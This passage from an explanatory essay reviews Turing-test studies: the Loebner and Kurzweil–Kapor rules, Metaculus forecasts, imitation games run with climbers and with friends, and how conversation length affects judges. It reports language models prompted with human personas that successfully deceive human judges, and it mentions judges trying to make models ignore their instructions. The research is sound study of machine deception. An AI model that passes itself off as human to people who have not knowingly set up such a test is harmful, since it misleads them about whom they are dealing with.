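When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish and seeing whether the program later repeated it. The rules of the first Loebner contest forbade this as "trickery or guile". Three decades later, nonsense was among the approaches associated with the most accurate verdicts in the UC San Diego games. The Loebner contest closely fits the critics' view because it combined lay judges, short conversations and a ban on one of the best tactics. Its judges made errors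 that experts would probably have avoided.

Later contests were more demanding. Rounds lasted between 5 and 25 minutes, depending on the year, and some of the judges were experts. One of the four judges in 2014 described the contest in Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?*. Two of the others were computer scientists and the third was the television presenter James May. Each judge had four 25-minute rounds with a person and a program side by side, and could talk about anything. No program ever won the silver medal, which required convincing three of the four judges, although Temtsin and colleagues put the requirement at half.

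This record doesn't show how much the longer rounds or the expert judges mattered, because the programs were so weak that they might have failed under almost any conditions. The contest also ended before modern chatbots appeared. Some forecasters still regard it as a serious standard. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) discusses a forecasting question about "weakly general AI" that sets four conditions. Its writer considers the hardest to be a test at the level of the silver medal, the only one of the four in which people actively try to make the machine fail.

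### Kurzweil and Kapor's two-hour interviews

Kurzweil bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, and Kapor bet that none would. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit organisation that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules:

- A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to take it, and they choose the third member together. If they can't agree, the foundation chooses.
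- The committee appoints three judges, using its "best judgment". The rules neither require nor exclude expertise. They do require people whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, and they count an external computer as an enhancement, so a judge presumably couldn't ask a chatbot for help.
- The committee also appoints three human witnesses, known as foils, whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. The fourth witness is the computer. All four may invent their life stories.
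- Each judge interviews each witness by text for two hours. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours for one trial. A session consists of at least three trials.
- Each judge then labels every witness human or machine, and ranks the four from least to most human.
- To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Its median rank must also equal or exceed that of at least two of the three foils.

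Each judge would therefore question each witness for 48 times as long as in a five-minute game split equally between two witnesses. The rules address the shortage of time but not the other complaints, because the committee could still choose three judges who know nothing about AI, and the computer could still play a teenager who knows very little.

### The long, informed, adversarial test

The most demanding proposal comes from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Its question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) defines each adjective. In a "long" test, the machine communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. In an "informed" test, all the judges and human witnesses have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. In an "adversarial" test, the judges do their best to expose the machine, and the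 human witnesses do their best to show that they are human.

The pass mark is low. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human witnesses. With five human witnesses, it passes if half of the judges pick a human rather than the machine as the most likely impostor.

In October 2025, the median forecast of 175 people was that a machine would first pass the informed test on 10 May 2029, and the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2026 to October 2033. This implies little more than an even chance of a pass before 2030. Forecasters were more confident about the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor. In answer to *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), 525 of them gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass under the bet's rules before 2030.

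The gap may mean that forecasters expect expert judges to be harder to fool. It may also exist because the two groups of forecasters were different, or because the organisation behind the bet plans a final session in 2029, while nobody has promised to hold the informed test.

Traders on the prediction market Manifold's *AGI When?* disagreed about how much can be inferred from GPT-4.5's result about these harder tests. One thought it was strong evidence that AI could pass a two-hour test, or soon would. Another was unimpressed by the interrogators, who could have been right half the time by choosing at random. But the interrogators received no feedback, so they couldn't have known that their judgement was worse than chance. A third trader doubted that developers would ever train a machine to lie well enough to pass. If they don't, even a very capable machine might fail a long test because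 of its honesty.

### Whether people would pass

A hard enough test might also fail real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports that interrogators in its two-party games took about three in ten of the human witnesses for machines. Longer questioning may not reduce such errors, and a witness's expert knowledge can make them more likely. At the first Loebner contest, three of the ten judges classed Cynthia Clay, a Shakespeare enthusiast, as a computer. Shieber reports that at least one of them did so because she knew too much about Shakespeare.

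The rules of the Kurzweil-Kapor bet are open to this objection. Suppose that a machine imitates people perfectly, so that the judges rank the four witnesses at random, and that each judge labels only the lowest-ranked witness a machine. The machine would pass a trial 56% of the time, and the human foils would do no better under the same rules. The rules don't specify how many of the three trials the machine has to pass. It would pass at least one 92% of the time, but all three only 18% of the time.

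Metaculus largely avoids the problem by combining strict conditions with a low pass mark. If the judges couldn't tell a machine from five human witnesses, and so guessed at random, each would have a five-in-six chance of naming a human as the impostor. A machine that failed such a test would almost certainly have differed from people in a way the judges could detect.

The objection is weaker still in a three-party test, where the human wins whenever the machine loses.

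### How the evidence could test this view

If the critics are right, machines should pass less often when judges have more time, know more about language models, or have more to gain by being right. A fair comparison would use the same machine and prompt throughout and change one condition at a time. In a two-party test, experimenters would also have to check that the human pass rate had not fallen by as much as the machine's.

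If a machine's pass rate starts well above 50%, it would have to fall clearly below 50% to support the critics' view. A drop from 73% to 50% would only mean that the judges were no longer misled.

Longer conversations should partly make up for less expertise, and vice versa. Lay judges who ask many questions may eventually come across one that exposes the machine, while experts should need only a few. If well-paid experts still did no better than chance after an hour or two, the ease of the earlier tests could no longer explain the machines' success.

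## The view that the outcome depends on what judge and witness share

Sociologists who run imitation games would rather have a judge who belongs to the same community as the human witness, whereas the critics' ideal judge knows how language models fail. On the sociologists' view, the expertise that counts is group membership, because it gives the judge common ground with the human witness, meaning knowledge they share from belonging to the same place or community. For example, a nurse who questions two people claiming to be nurses can ask about a night shift and notice which of them leaves out what a real nurse would mention, without knowing anything about impostors.

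Harry Collins and Robert Evans of Cardiff University developed this approach in games where all the players were human, and Otto Segersven and Ilkka Arminen in Finland have applied it to language models. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) describe passing as a relation between how fluent the imitator is in a group's way of talking and how well the judge can use criteria that distinguish real members. The judge detects the imitator when that ability exceeds the imitator's fluency, so the same machine could fool one community and fail in another.

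Knowledge that the judge shares with a human witness helps the judge only if the language model can't reproduce it. Two chemists both know the periodic table, but language models can answer questions about it too. The judge needs something that members of the group know but seldom write down, or something too recent or too local to be in the model's training data.

### Talking like a member

Collins spent nearly ten years among physicists who look for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space-time. He was not a physicist, but he learnt to argue with them about the noise in their detectors. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) call this ability interactional expertise. It is fluency in the language of a practice, and a person can acquire it by talking with practitioners, without joining in the work. Someone who can also do the work has contributory expertise.

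Collins later passed as a gravitational wave physicist in an imitation game, under rules that helped him. The judges could not set mathematical problems, and nobody asked personal questions, such as who had supervised the player's doctorate. The organisers edited the answers to hide obvious differences of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the technical content. These restrictions suited a test of whether Collins understood the physics, but they also removed much of the common ground that real physicists could have used to catch him.

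Collins and Evans also make a bolder claim, which they call the "strong interactional hypothesis". Someone who has only talked with practitioners can, they propose, in principle become indistinguishable from them in any test that uses language alone. They didn't really believe this when they began testing sighted and blind players, and were surprised not to find where it failed. They now think it needs changing for some conditions that affect early brain development.

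The approach also assumes that a group's members have something recognisable in common. *Groups and Individuals*, a study of gender that uses the imitation game, defends this assumption and finds shared marks of membership among people who differ considerably. Segersven and Henttonen argue, however, that judges need an active group with a shared language. Left-handed people, for instance, may share too little culture to recognise one another in a chat. The judge must also know which questions to ask, a skill that a University of Helsinki project on teaching with imitation games calls interactional competence.

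### The identification ratio

Researchers in this tradition usually score a game with the identification ratio, which allows for judges who can't decide:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

Suppose 40 judges each give one verdict, and 24 verdicts are correct, 10 are incorrect and 6 are undecided. The ratio is (24 − 10) / 40, or 0.35. It can range from −1, if every verdict is wrong, to 1, if every verdict is correct. Guessing gives a ratio of about 0.

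When no judge is undecided, the ratio is twice the accuracy minus 1. GPT-4.5's pass rate of 73% means an accuracy of 27%, which gives a ratio of −0.46. Undecided judges affect the ratio as if they had guessed and split evenly. If the six undecided judges had done so, there would have been 27 correct verdicts and 13 incorrect ones, giving an accuracy of 67.5% and the same ratio of 0.35. Leaving them out would have given a higher accuracy of 24 out of 34, or 71%.

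Segersven and Henttonen made every judge choose a witness and rate their confidence from 1 to 4, then counted any choice with a rating of 1 as undecided. This could understate the judges' skill, because unsure judges may still be right more than half the time.

A ratio near 0 can result from a skilful imitator or from poor judges, and the ratio alone doesn't show which. The researchers therefore also collect the judges' questions and reasons to find out which criteria the judges used and whether those criteria worked.

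### What blind and sighted judges notice

The best evidence that membership helps judges comes from a study that didn't involve machines. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a street at traffic lights. Each gave one honest description and one while pretending to belong to the other group. The judges were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people who rarely met anyone blind, and 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around. Each judge read or listened to all 32 descriptions, one at a time, and decided whether each was genuine.

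The table gives each group's d′, the measure of how well judges tell two kinds of witness apart. Zero is chance.

| Judges | Detecting sighted people who posed as blind | Detecting blind people who posed as sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

For a judge who favours neither answer, a d′ of 0.94 means about 68% accuracy and 0.44 means about 59%. Blind and sighted judges were each better at recognising genuine people from their own group. The blind judges were 56 on average and the sighted judges 21, but age or general shrewdness can't easily explain why each group had this advantage.

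The descriptions suggest what members could recognise. One blind participant described lining up with the straight part of the kerb and waving a hand so that turning drivers would notice a person with a guide dog. A sighted pretender described listening for traffic and the beeping of the crossing, as most people might imagine a blind person doing. Length was also a clue, as the blind participants' descriptions averaged 338 words and the imitations 184, though any judge could have noticed that difference.

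The specialists scored between the other groups when judging sighted pretenders, as expected if they had picked up some of the language through their work. But their lead over ordinary sighted judges could be due to chance.

The judges couldn't ask questions, so the study measures how well members read a finished text, not how well they question a partner. Its pretenders, at least the sighted ones, also had little contact with the group they were imitating, whereas a language model is trained on text written by both groups.

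### The test among rock climbers

Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, tried the approach on ChatGPT-4 in a pilot study with rock climbers. The climbers could ask anything they thought would distinguish a fellow climber from the machine. ChatGPT passed as a climber in several areas of conversation, but its talk about bodily experience revealed that it was a machine. According to Segersven and Henttonen, it used climbing slang fluently and got the facts right, but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

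Climbing slang shows how narrow the gap can be between knowing a term and having experienced what it describes. Climbers call a big fall on a rope a "whipper" and swinging off the wall a "barn door". University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research on how experienced climbers come to feel such terms in their bodies as well as understand them. A model can learn the definition of "whipper" from a glossary, but it will have more difficulty describing what a climber notices just before one, especially if the judge has taken several.

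If the strong interactional hypothesis is right, someone who has never climbed but has spent years among climbers should be able to talk about fear as climbers do. The model would then have failed because it hadn't learnt enough of how climbers talk about fear, not because it has no body, and a later model might learn more. Collins and Evans recall that Collins had agreed that a computer could do without a human-like body, but doubted that it could be socialised into a community.

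Segersven and Arminen were cautious too, writing that the model "(still)" fell short. Their study was a pilot, and developers have long since surpassed the model it tested. Because the judges were climbers, the study also can't show whether an attentive outsider would have noticed the same weakness.

Insiders can also be confidently wrong. In earlier games between people, an outsider's clumsy use of local language was the most reliable giveaway, but in Segersven and Henttonen's Finnish-language test of a newer ChatGPT model, colloquial Finnish usually led judges to mistake the machine for the person. A judge who knows how real members talk can still be fooled if they wrongly assume that a machine can't talk that way. Segersven and Henttonen therefore say the result depends on the judges' understanding of AI as well as the model's competence, its prompt and the markers that group members share.

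### Judges who know the person imitated

A judge and witness share the most when they know each other. Several experimenters have tested whether a model can imitate a particular person well enough to fool that person's friends.

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, built imitations of 12 people. The judges were 114 acquaintances, ranging from people who barely knew them to close family. Each judge chatted for three minutes with a single partner, who was either the real person or a model, starting from a topic such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza or a favourite holiday. The results depended heavily on how the researchers had built the imitation:

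| Partner | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with a sample of the person's messages and a memory system | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the same help | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the person's messages, with a memory system | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

Judges took the best imitation for human 26 percentage points less often than the real person. If half the chats had been with each, judges would have been right 63% of the time, or 83% with GPT-4o as the imitator. Despite knowing the real person, judges mistook them for a machine in three out of ten chats, about as often as strangers mistook human witnesses for machines in the two-party tests at UC San Diego.

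Judges who texted the person more often were more accurate, and so were judges with more experience of AI. Friends and even siblings struggled if they seldom texted. Familiarity with the person's messages was apparently the common ground that helped, and affection or years of acquaintance couldn't replace it. The effect of AI experience supports the critics of short tests, who want judges to know about machines. Most of the judges were computer science students, so the study provides little evidence about people who know the witness well but have never used a chatbot.

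The successful questions were often ordinary. Judges consistently exposed the models by asking about the recent Super Bowl half-time show or about current conditions where their partner was. Trying to make the model ignore its instructions worked less well, partly because judges relied on outdated tricks, and asking "Are you AI?" failed. Shi and colleagues attribute the models' weakness to their lack of current information. A model with live web search could answer the question about the half-time show, but it would still have to invent details of its supposed surroundings.

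### The Personal Imitation Game

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested such an imitation in a three-party game. The interrogator chats with two players for up to ten minutes and decides which one is a particular friend. One player is the friend, called the target, and the other is an impersonator who also knows the target. All three discuss an imaginary task, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The organisers warned players in the all-human games that they would forfeit the prize if they asked personal questions unrelated to the task, because a question about last year's birthday present, for example, could settle the game at once.

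They first ran 30 rounds with groups of three people who knew one another well. Interrogators identified the target in 17 rounds (57%), an identification ratio of 0.13. This was not clearly better than guessing, even though nearly every round lasted the full ten minutes. All three interrogators in the closest group were wrong, while all six in the two next-closest groups were right. Closeness may help both sides, because a good friend knows what to look for and what to imitate.

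For the second study, the researchers built an imitation of their lead author with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave the model relevant extracts from ten years of his messages, his personality test scores, a description of his writing style and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends and colleagues played without knowing that a machine was involved.

- In ten rounds, the machine played the part of the author while a human friend tried to imitate him. The interrogator chose the machine in 7 rounds.
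- In 20 rounds, the machine competed with the author himself. The interrogator chose the author in 13 rounds and the machine in 7.

Both results could mean that the machine imitates the author better than his friends do, though not perfectly, but they could also come from guessing. To differ clearly from chance, the machine would have needed 9 wins out of 10 against the friends, and the author 15 out of 20 against the machine. Even if the author's friends could pick him out 70% of the time, they would get at least 15 of 20 verdicts right in fewer than half of such experiments. The author also had to hold two chats at once in those rounds, which may have made him sound less like himself.

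The friends' comments are more informative than the totals. One noticed that the machine used "let's gooooo" too early, when the author usually saved it for the end of a conversation. Another expected the author to push back at an insult. A third picked him out because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The machine had seen the same exchange but didn't take up the reference. A stranger could have noticed the repeated emojis that others complained about, but would have had no reason to find New Orleans significant.

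### Acquaintances against strangers

None of these games had a comparison group of strangers. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) included one, although its judges read replies rather than holding a conversation. The researchers used about ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build five imitations of the volunteer from a small language model. The volunteer and each imitation then answered 60 questions about daily life and personal opinions. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the answers by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Five strangers did the same after reading a basic profile of the volunteer's work, education and background.

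The acquaintances put the volunteer's own answer first more often than any imitation's. The strangers didn't, and they rated one imitation significantly higher than the real person. That imitation could look up old messages, but the researchers hadn't trained it to write in the volunteer's style. Acquaintances found imitations without this training the least convincing.

One question was whether the volunteer preferred big cities or the slower life of small ones. The volunteer chose big cities, for the people and the exposure. The imitation that strangers had liked most overall gave a preference for cities, with an occasional wish for the quiet of a small town. A person could plausibly give that answer, but the acquaintances ranked it last among the imitations.

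This is the most direct support for the sociologists' view, because both groups judged the same answers and differed mainly in what they knew of the person. But there was only one volunteer, and Guo and colleagues had only 12 judges. Their significance tests use hundreds of rankings, many by the same few people, so the results are strong evidence about those judges but much weaker evidence about acquaintances and strangers in general.

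The strangers' task was also odd, because they had to say which answer came from a person they had never met, and a profile gives little help with that. Recognising a friend is a different task from recognising a human being. In the Personal Imitation Game, 14 of the 20 friends said afterwards that they had not suspected an AI, and some of those 14 had correctly chosen the author. These judges could tell that the other player wasn't their friend but still took it for a person. Knowing someone well may therefore help a judge detect an imitation of that person without making the judge any better at detecting a machine that poses as no particular person.

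### Students who share a campus

The UC San Diego experiments provide a rough test of this view with ordinary strangers. The undergraduates, who shared a campus with their human witnesses, were more accurate overall than the Prolific workers, as the sociologists would predict.

Even so, the students usually picked GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt as the human over a fellow student. That is hard to explain if sharing a campus gives a judge a strong advantage. The students may have seldom used what they shared, since most interrogators made small talk. The model's prompt also included facts about psychology courses, which gave it some of the same common ground. A question about the queue outside the lecture hall that morning would have better tested whether sharing a campus helps.

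The gap between the groups may have nothing to do with the campus, since they also differed in age and in what they received for taking part. The students did somewhat better even against ELIZA, which judges can recognize without local knowledge. That difference could be chance, but it could also mean the students paid more attention.

The study of blind and sighted judges suggests a better design, in which students from two universities question human witnesses from both, with the same machine as the other witness each time. If common ground matters, each group should do better when the human witness comes from its own university. If one group does better with both sets of witnesses, the explanation is more likely to be age, effort or experience with chatbots.

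## Whether longer conversations expose the machine

Judges need time to ask questions that draw on what they have in common with a witness or what they know about language models. Critics of the five-minute tests therefore expect judges to identify the machine more often in longer conversations. But longer conversations could also make judges less accurate if they misinterpret the additional answers.

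### How evidence could add up

A simple illustrative model shows how either could happen. Suppose that in a three-party test, each exchange gives the interrogator an impression of which witness is human, positive if it favours the real human and negative if it favours the machine. The impressions are independent and vary at random around an average m, with standard deviation s. The interrogator adds them up and chooses the witness whom the total favours.

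After n exchanges, the total is n × m on average. Its scatter grows only to s × √n, because random ups and downs partly cancel out. Dividing the average by the scatter gives the interrogator's sensitivity:

sensitivity = (m / s) × √n

A normal, or bell-shaped, curve converts sensitivity into accuracy. A sensitivity of 0 gives 50%, 0.5 gives 69% and 1 gives 84%. Since sensitivity grows with the square root of the length, three times as many exchanges multiply it by about 1.7. At a steady pace of questions, accuracy would change like this:

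| After 5 minutes | After 15 minutes | After an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 86% | 98% |
| 55% | 59% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 35% | 25% | 9% |

An interrogator who starts at 55% accuracy improves slowly and would need almost two and a half hours to reach 75%. One who starts at 35% is following a misleading cue, such as slang from a machine with a persona prompt, and more slang makes the wrong verdict more likely. Extra time could only help in the earlier example, where every question had a 2% chance of exposing the machine and none could mislead the interrogator.

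The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a machine that uses slang in its first message will probably use it in its tenth, which then adds little evidence. If any two impressions from the same game had a correlation of 0.2, an interrogator who is right 55% of the time after four exchanges could not get past 57%, however long the conversation.

An average of 50% can also hide how conversation length affects individual judges. If half of them start at 65% and the other half at 35%, tripling the number of exchanges would move them to 75% and 25% without changing the average.

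### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen tested the effect of time by repeating their Prolific experiment with 15-minute games. They recruited 205 workers, who completed 396 games. Each person played two rounds as the interrogator and two as the witness, and nobody could finish early. The median conversation had 22 messages, so a typical interrogator saw about 11 replies from each witness instead of four. LLaMA and GPT-5 had the persona prompt from the earlier experiments, and ELIZA was again the control.

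| Machine | Pass rate after 5 minutes (Prolific) | Pass rate after 15 minutes (Prolific) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 76% of 147 games | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | 59% of 150 games |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 65% of 139 games | 56% of 151 games |
| ELIZA | 27% of 73 games | 17% of 95 games |

LLaMA offers the best comparison because the model and prompt stayed the same. Among Prolific workers, its pass rate fell from 65% (90 of 139 games) to 56% (84 of 151) when the conversations went from five minutes to 15. The fall disappears if the five-minute figure includes the undergraduates, who were harder to fool and brought that rate down to 56%.

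If conversation length made no difference, a change at least that large in either direction would happen by chance about 11% of the time. The counts are compatible with anything from a two-point loss of accuracy to a 20-point gain. ELIZA's pass rate fell by 11 points, and a change that large would happen by chance about one time in ten. Chance is less likely to produce both falls together, so interrogators in the longer games were probably somewhat more accurate.

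The ELIZA result fits the square-root rule well. Interrogators identified the human in 73% of five-minute games against ELIZA. The rule predicts 86% after 15 minutes, and the actual figure was 83%. The rule fails for LLaMA. If interrogators had just collected more of the same misleading evidence, their accuracy would have dropped from 35% to about 25%, but it rose to 44%. Perhaps some of them began to distrust the slang after seeing more of it, or eventually asked a more useful question.

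These interrogators still didn't learn to detect the machine. They were right in 44% of 151 games, which is compatible with a true rate between about 36% and 52%, so at best they were slightly better than chance. Against GPT-5 they were right in 41% of games, and the machine beat the humans by a barely statistically significant margin.

GPT-5's 59% is well below GPT-4.5's 76%, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Temtsin and colleagues point out that the change of model or the longer games could explain it. The persona prompt may also have mattered, since Jones and Bergen had picked it because it worked well with GPT-4.5 and LLaMA. The drop from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was only seven points larger than LLaMA's, a difference that could easily be chance.

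Jones and Bergen also didn't randomly assign interrogators to short or long games. They ran the 15-minute games later, with different people, fewer rounds per person and no early exit. People who had to stay for the full 15 minutes may have paid more attention, or may have been a more careful group to begin with. An experiment that gave half of one group five minutes and the other half fifteen would remove most of these doubts.

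Barring early exits at least removed one source of bias. In the five-minute games, interrogators who talked longer were less accurate against ELIZA, probably because those who recognised it stopped early, leaving the puzzled ones to carry on.

In the 15-minute games, every pair had the same amount of time, but some exchanged more messages than others. The number of messages had no detectable relation to accuracy, either overall or for any one machine. This makes it less likely that the small improvement came from seeing more replies, but doesn't rule it out, because a fast typist who sends many short messages may learn no more than someone who sends a few careful ones.

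### Games without a time limit

Temtsin and colleagues set no limit on conversation length. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 37 interrogators each played one game, chatting with a human and GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, until they had decided which was which. Each interrogator first practised chatting on two laptops at once, then sat in a separate room with one laptop for each witness. They gave their verdict by labelling one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN".

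Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 games in which interrogators tried to tell GPT-4-Turbo from a person. The median game lasted about 12 minutes, and 36 of the 37 verdicts were correct. In another 37 games, with a median length of 24 minutes, different interrogators tried to tell a woman from a man pretending to be one, and only 16 verdicts were correct. (One sentence in the paper's results swaps the two scores, but the tables and abstract match the figures here.) Following Turing, the researchers compared how often the machine fooled interrogators with how often the men did. By that benchmark GPT-4-Turbo failed badly, since it fooled one interrogator while the men fooled 21.

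Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why machines passed in other experiments, but their own results offer little support for this. The verdict was correct in all four games that ended within five minutes, and they found no significant relation between game length and accuracy.

That check can't settle whether longer conversations expose the machine. It combined the games with the machine and the games with the men, and 21 of the 22 errors came from the games with the men, so in effect it tested whether time helps people tell men from women. The machine games produced only one error, which is too few to show much about the effect of duration. Even if that error had come in the shortest game, there would have been a one-in-37 chance of that happening if duration had no effect.

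The way the machine was set up to pose as a person is a better explanation for the 97% accuracy. Its prompt asked for "formal language" in answers of up to two sentences, but also for frequent grammatical errors, an odd combination for a student in a chat. The prompt also told the model to wait before answering, as if it were thinking and typing. A language model can't do this by itself, so the replies may have arrived suspiciously fast unless the chat software added a delay. Temtsin and colleagues chose the model after asking candidate models a few questions, and preferred it to GPT-4 because it was cheaper. Jones and Bergen had chosen theirs after more testing.

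Judges can usually identify a weakly disguised chatbot in less than 12 minutes. Undergraduates at UC San Diego picked the human over GPT-4o without a persona in 83% of their five-minute games. By the square-root rule, 83% after five minutes becomes about 93% after 12, which is quite compatible with 36 correct verdicts out of 37. Extra time may well have helped these interrogators, as it seems to have helped against ELIZA, but in both cases judges could already recognise the machine without it.

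Temtsin and colleagues advise against limits on the interrogator. For planning, they suggest allowing about 23 minutes for each game with a machine, enough for 90% of the machine games in their own study. They note that the machines in the 15-minute replication passed by a smaller margin than GPT-4.5 had, and ask whether even longer games would reverse the result.

### Long games in Finnish

In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran much longer games with a much newer model, GPT-5.2. They recruited players through Tampere University's participant database, and 36 people completed a game. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

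They expected the machine to fail because Finnish makes up a small part of language models' training text, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Most people who signed up also used language models at least monthly, so they had some idea of how a chatbot writes.

Each judge sent the same question to another player and the machine, and saw both answers at the same time. The judge then chose who they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Judges had to do this at least three times before giving a final verdict on the whole conversation.

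The final verdicts were 17 correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, an identification ratio of 0.03. Judges who had up to an hour and a half did no better than chance. With so few games, the true accuracy of those who decided could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model, had it generate the persona prompt, and added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. The prompt described a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who writes casually, avoids lists and is sometimes unsure. Because the model generated the persona, the earlier objection that a person had to work out how the machine could seem human is weaker here. However, the prompt also makes a long game less revealing. It allowed the character to forget details, change its mind slightly and answer evasively, so an inconsistency between early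 and late answers would look like part of the character.

Segersven and Henttonen sorted the 178 rounds of questioning by what the judge relied on:

| What the judge relied on | Rounds | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Memories, feelings, tastes and routines | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known or supposed limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
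| Physical surroundings and the senses | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

The categories are rather rough, since the two researchers initially disagreed about 39% of the rounds and settled them by discussion. The result for language is still clear, because judges who relied on it were wrong much more often than right. Half of the judges began with language.

Colloquial Finnish misled the judges more often than any other cue. Sixteen judges cited it as a sign of a human in 23 rounds, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. In one round, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The machine said not to worry so much about what others think, in casual spelling with a comma missing. The human recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge mistook the machine for the human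 because of its spelling.

Without those 23 rounds, the judges would have had 64 correct answers, 55 incorrect and 36 undecided. They would have been right in 54% of the rounds they decided, which is too close to chance to count as detection. Warning judges about colloquial Finnish might therefore have kept them from being misled, but it wouldn't have given them a reliable way to spot GPT-5.2.

Other cues worked better. Judges who asked about the witness's life were right more often than wrong. So were judges who tested the supposed weaknesses of language models, although that result could be chance. Those who asked about the witness's life nonetheless tended to be less confident in their final verdicts, perhaps because they found personal answers harder to interpret than spelling.

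A long conversation should be especially useful for checking whether a witness contradicts itself. Only six judges relied on consistency, in nine rounds, and it didn't help them. Most judges seem to have treated the game as a series of separate questions, which wastes much of the benefit of a long game.

The extra questions made judges more certain but not noticeably more accurate. Their confidence ratings show that they were undecided in 24% of the single rounds but in only 8% of the final verdicts. Among those who decided, accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%.

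The judges' answers were also less independent than the square-root rule assumes. If every judgement had been a separate guess, the judges' individual averages would have been closer to zero. Instead, some judges were mostly right throughout the game and others mostly wrong. A judge who decides after the first answer may spend the remaining questions looking for reasons to keep that decision.

### Longer threads and recordings

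Some experimenters have varied the length of the material that judges read or hear. These judges can't ask questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about live conversations. They do show whether more material helps judges who have no control over it.

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed Prolific workers two discussion threads side by side, one by real Reddit users and the other by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B, a smaller relative of the LLaMA model in the UC San Diego games. Both threads had the same number of comments (1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16), with roughly the same number of words in each. The researchers predicted that readers would do better with longer threads.

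The 203 readers whose answers counted picked the human thread in 61% of 1,205 comparisons. Overall, length had no significant effect. The fitted trend amounts to a gain of only about four percentage points between one comment and 16. The estimates for each length are less smooth:

| Comments in the thread | Accuracy against GPT-4o | Accuracy against Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 49% |
| 2 | 67% | 57% |
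| 4 | 65% | 54% |
| 6 | 69% | 58% |
| 8 | 75% | 66% |
| 16 | 66% | 55% |

These figures come from a single statistical model that assumes length has the same effect for both machines, so the two columns necessarily rise and fall together. Only the result for eight comments differed significantly from the result for one. That difference is large and would probably remain significant after correcting for the comparison of five lengths.

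The GPT-4o figures fit the square-root rule surprisingly well up to eight comments. Starting from 60% for one comment, the rule predicts 76% for eight. For 16 comments it predicts 84%, far above the actual 66%. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that readers may have become tired, or that a long thread may contain enough natural-sounding variety to make the machine harder to detect. Fatigue or haste seems more likely, because readers given 16 comments could have read the first eight and ignored the rest.

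Reading several comments also lets people notice patterns that they can't see in a single comment. When Bouleimen and colleagues asked the most accurate readers what had helped them, about a fifth mentioned machine users who lacked personality or agreed with one another too much. Others noticed repetitive wording. The benefit may be smaller in a private chat, because the judge sees messages from only one machine.

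Speech gives a different result, probably because a voice can reveal a machine from the start. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking with nine systems that listen and reply aloud. They asked 397 listeners to judge these recordings, mixed with recordings of people talking to each other and of speech software reading scripted dialogues. The listeners gave 2,968 verdicts on recordings that lasted 20 to 60 seconds.

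No conversational system passed as human in more than about 30% of verdicts. Real speakers passed in 87% of verdicts on English recordings and 70% on Chinese ones. According to Li and colleagues, the systems kept track of the conversation nearly as well as people, but their rhythm, emotion and excessive politeness sounded artificial. A listener can hear flat intonation in the first few seconds, and another half-minute adds little evidence.

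Li and colleagues compared accuracy across recordings of different lengths and found no significant trend for any of the three kinds of speaker. With longer recordings, listeners were somewhat more accurate about real people and somewhat less accurate about both kinds of machine, which means they answered "human" more often. If this pattern is real, length made listeners more willing to believe a speaker was human without changing their ability to tell people from machines. But nobody had predicted the pattern, and the longer recordings were different conversations from the shorter ones, so length may have had no effect.

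Experience made a clearer difference than length. Listeners who said they were most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. In the UC San Diego text games, however, self-reported familiarity had no consistent effect. People who often use voice assistants may have learnt how they sound, and a persona prompt disguises a model's voice less than its writing style.

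### Minutes and exchanges

Very short tests don't always produce low accuracy. In *Human or Not?*, Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report on the online game of that name, which more than 1.5 million people played in a month. Players chatted for two minutes with one partner, either another player or a language model instructed to behave like a person. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall and in 60% of games with a language model.

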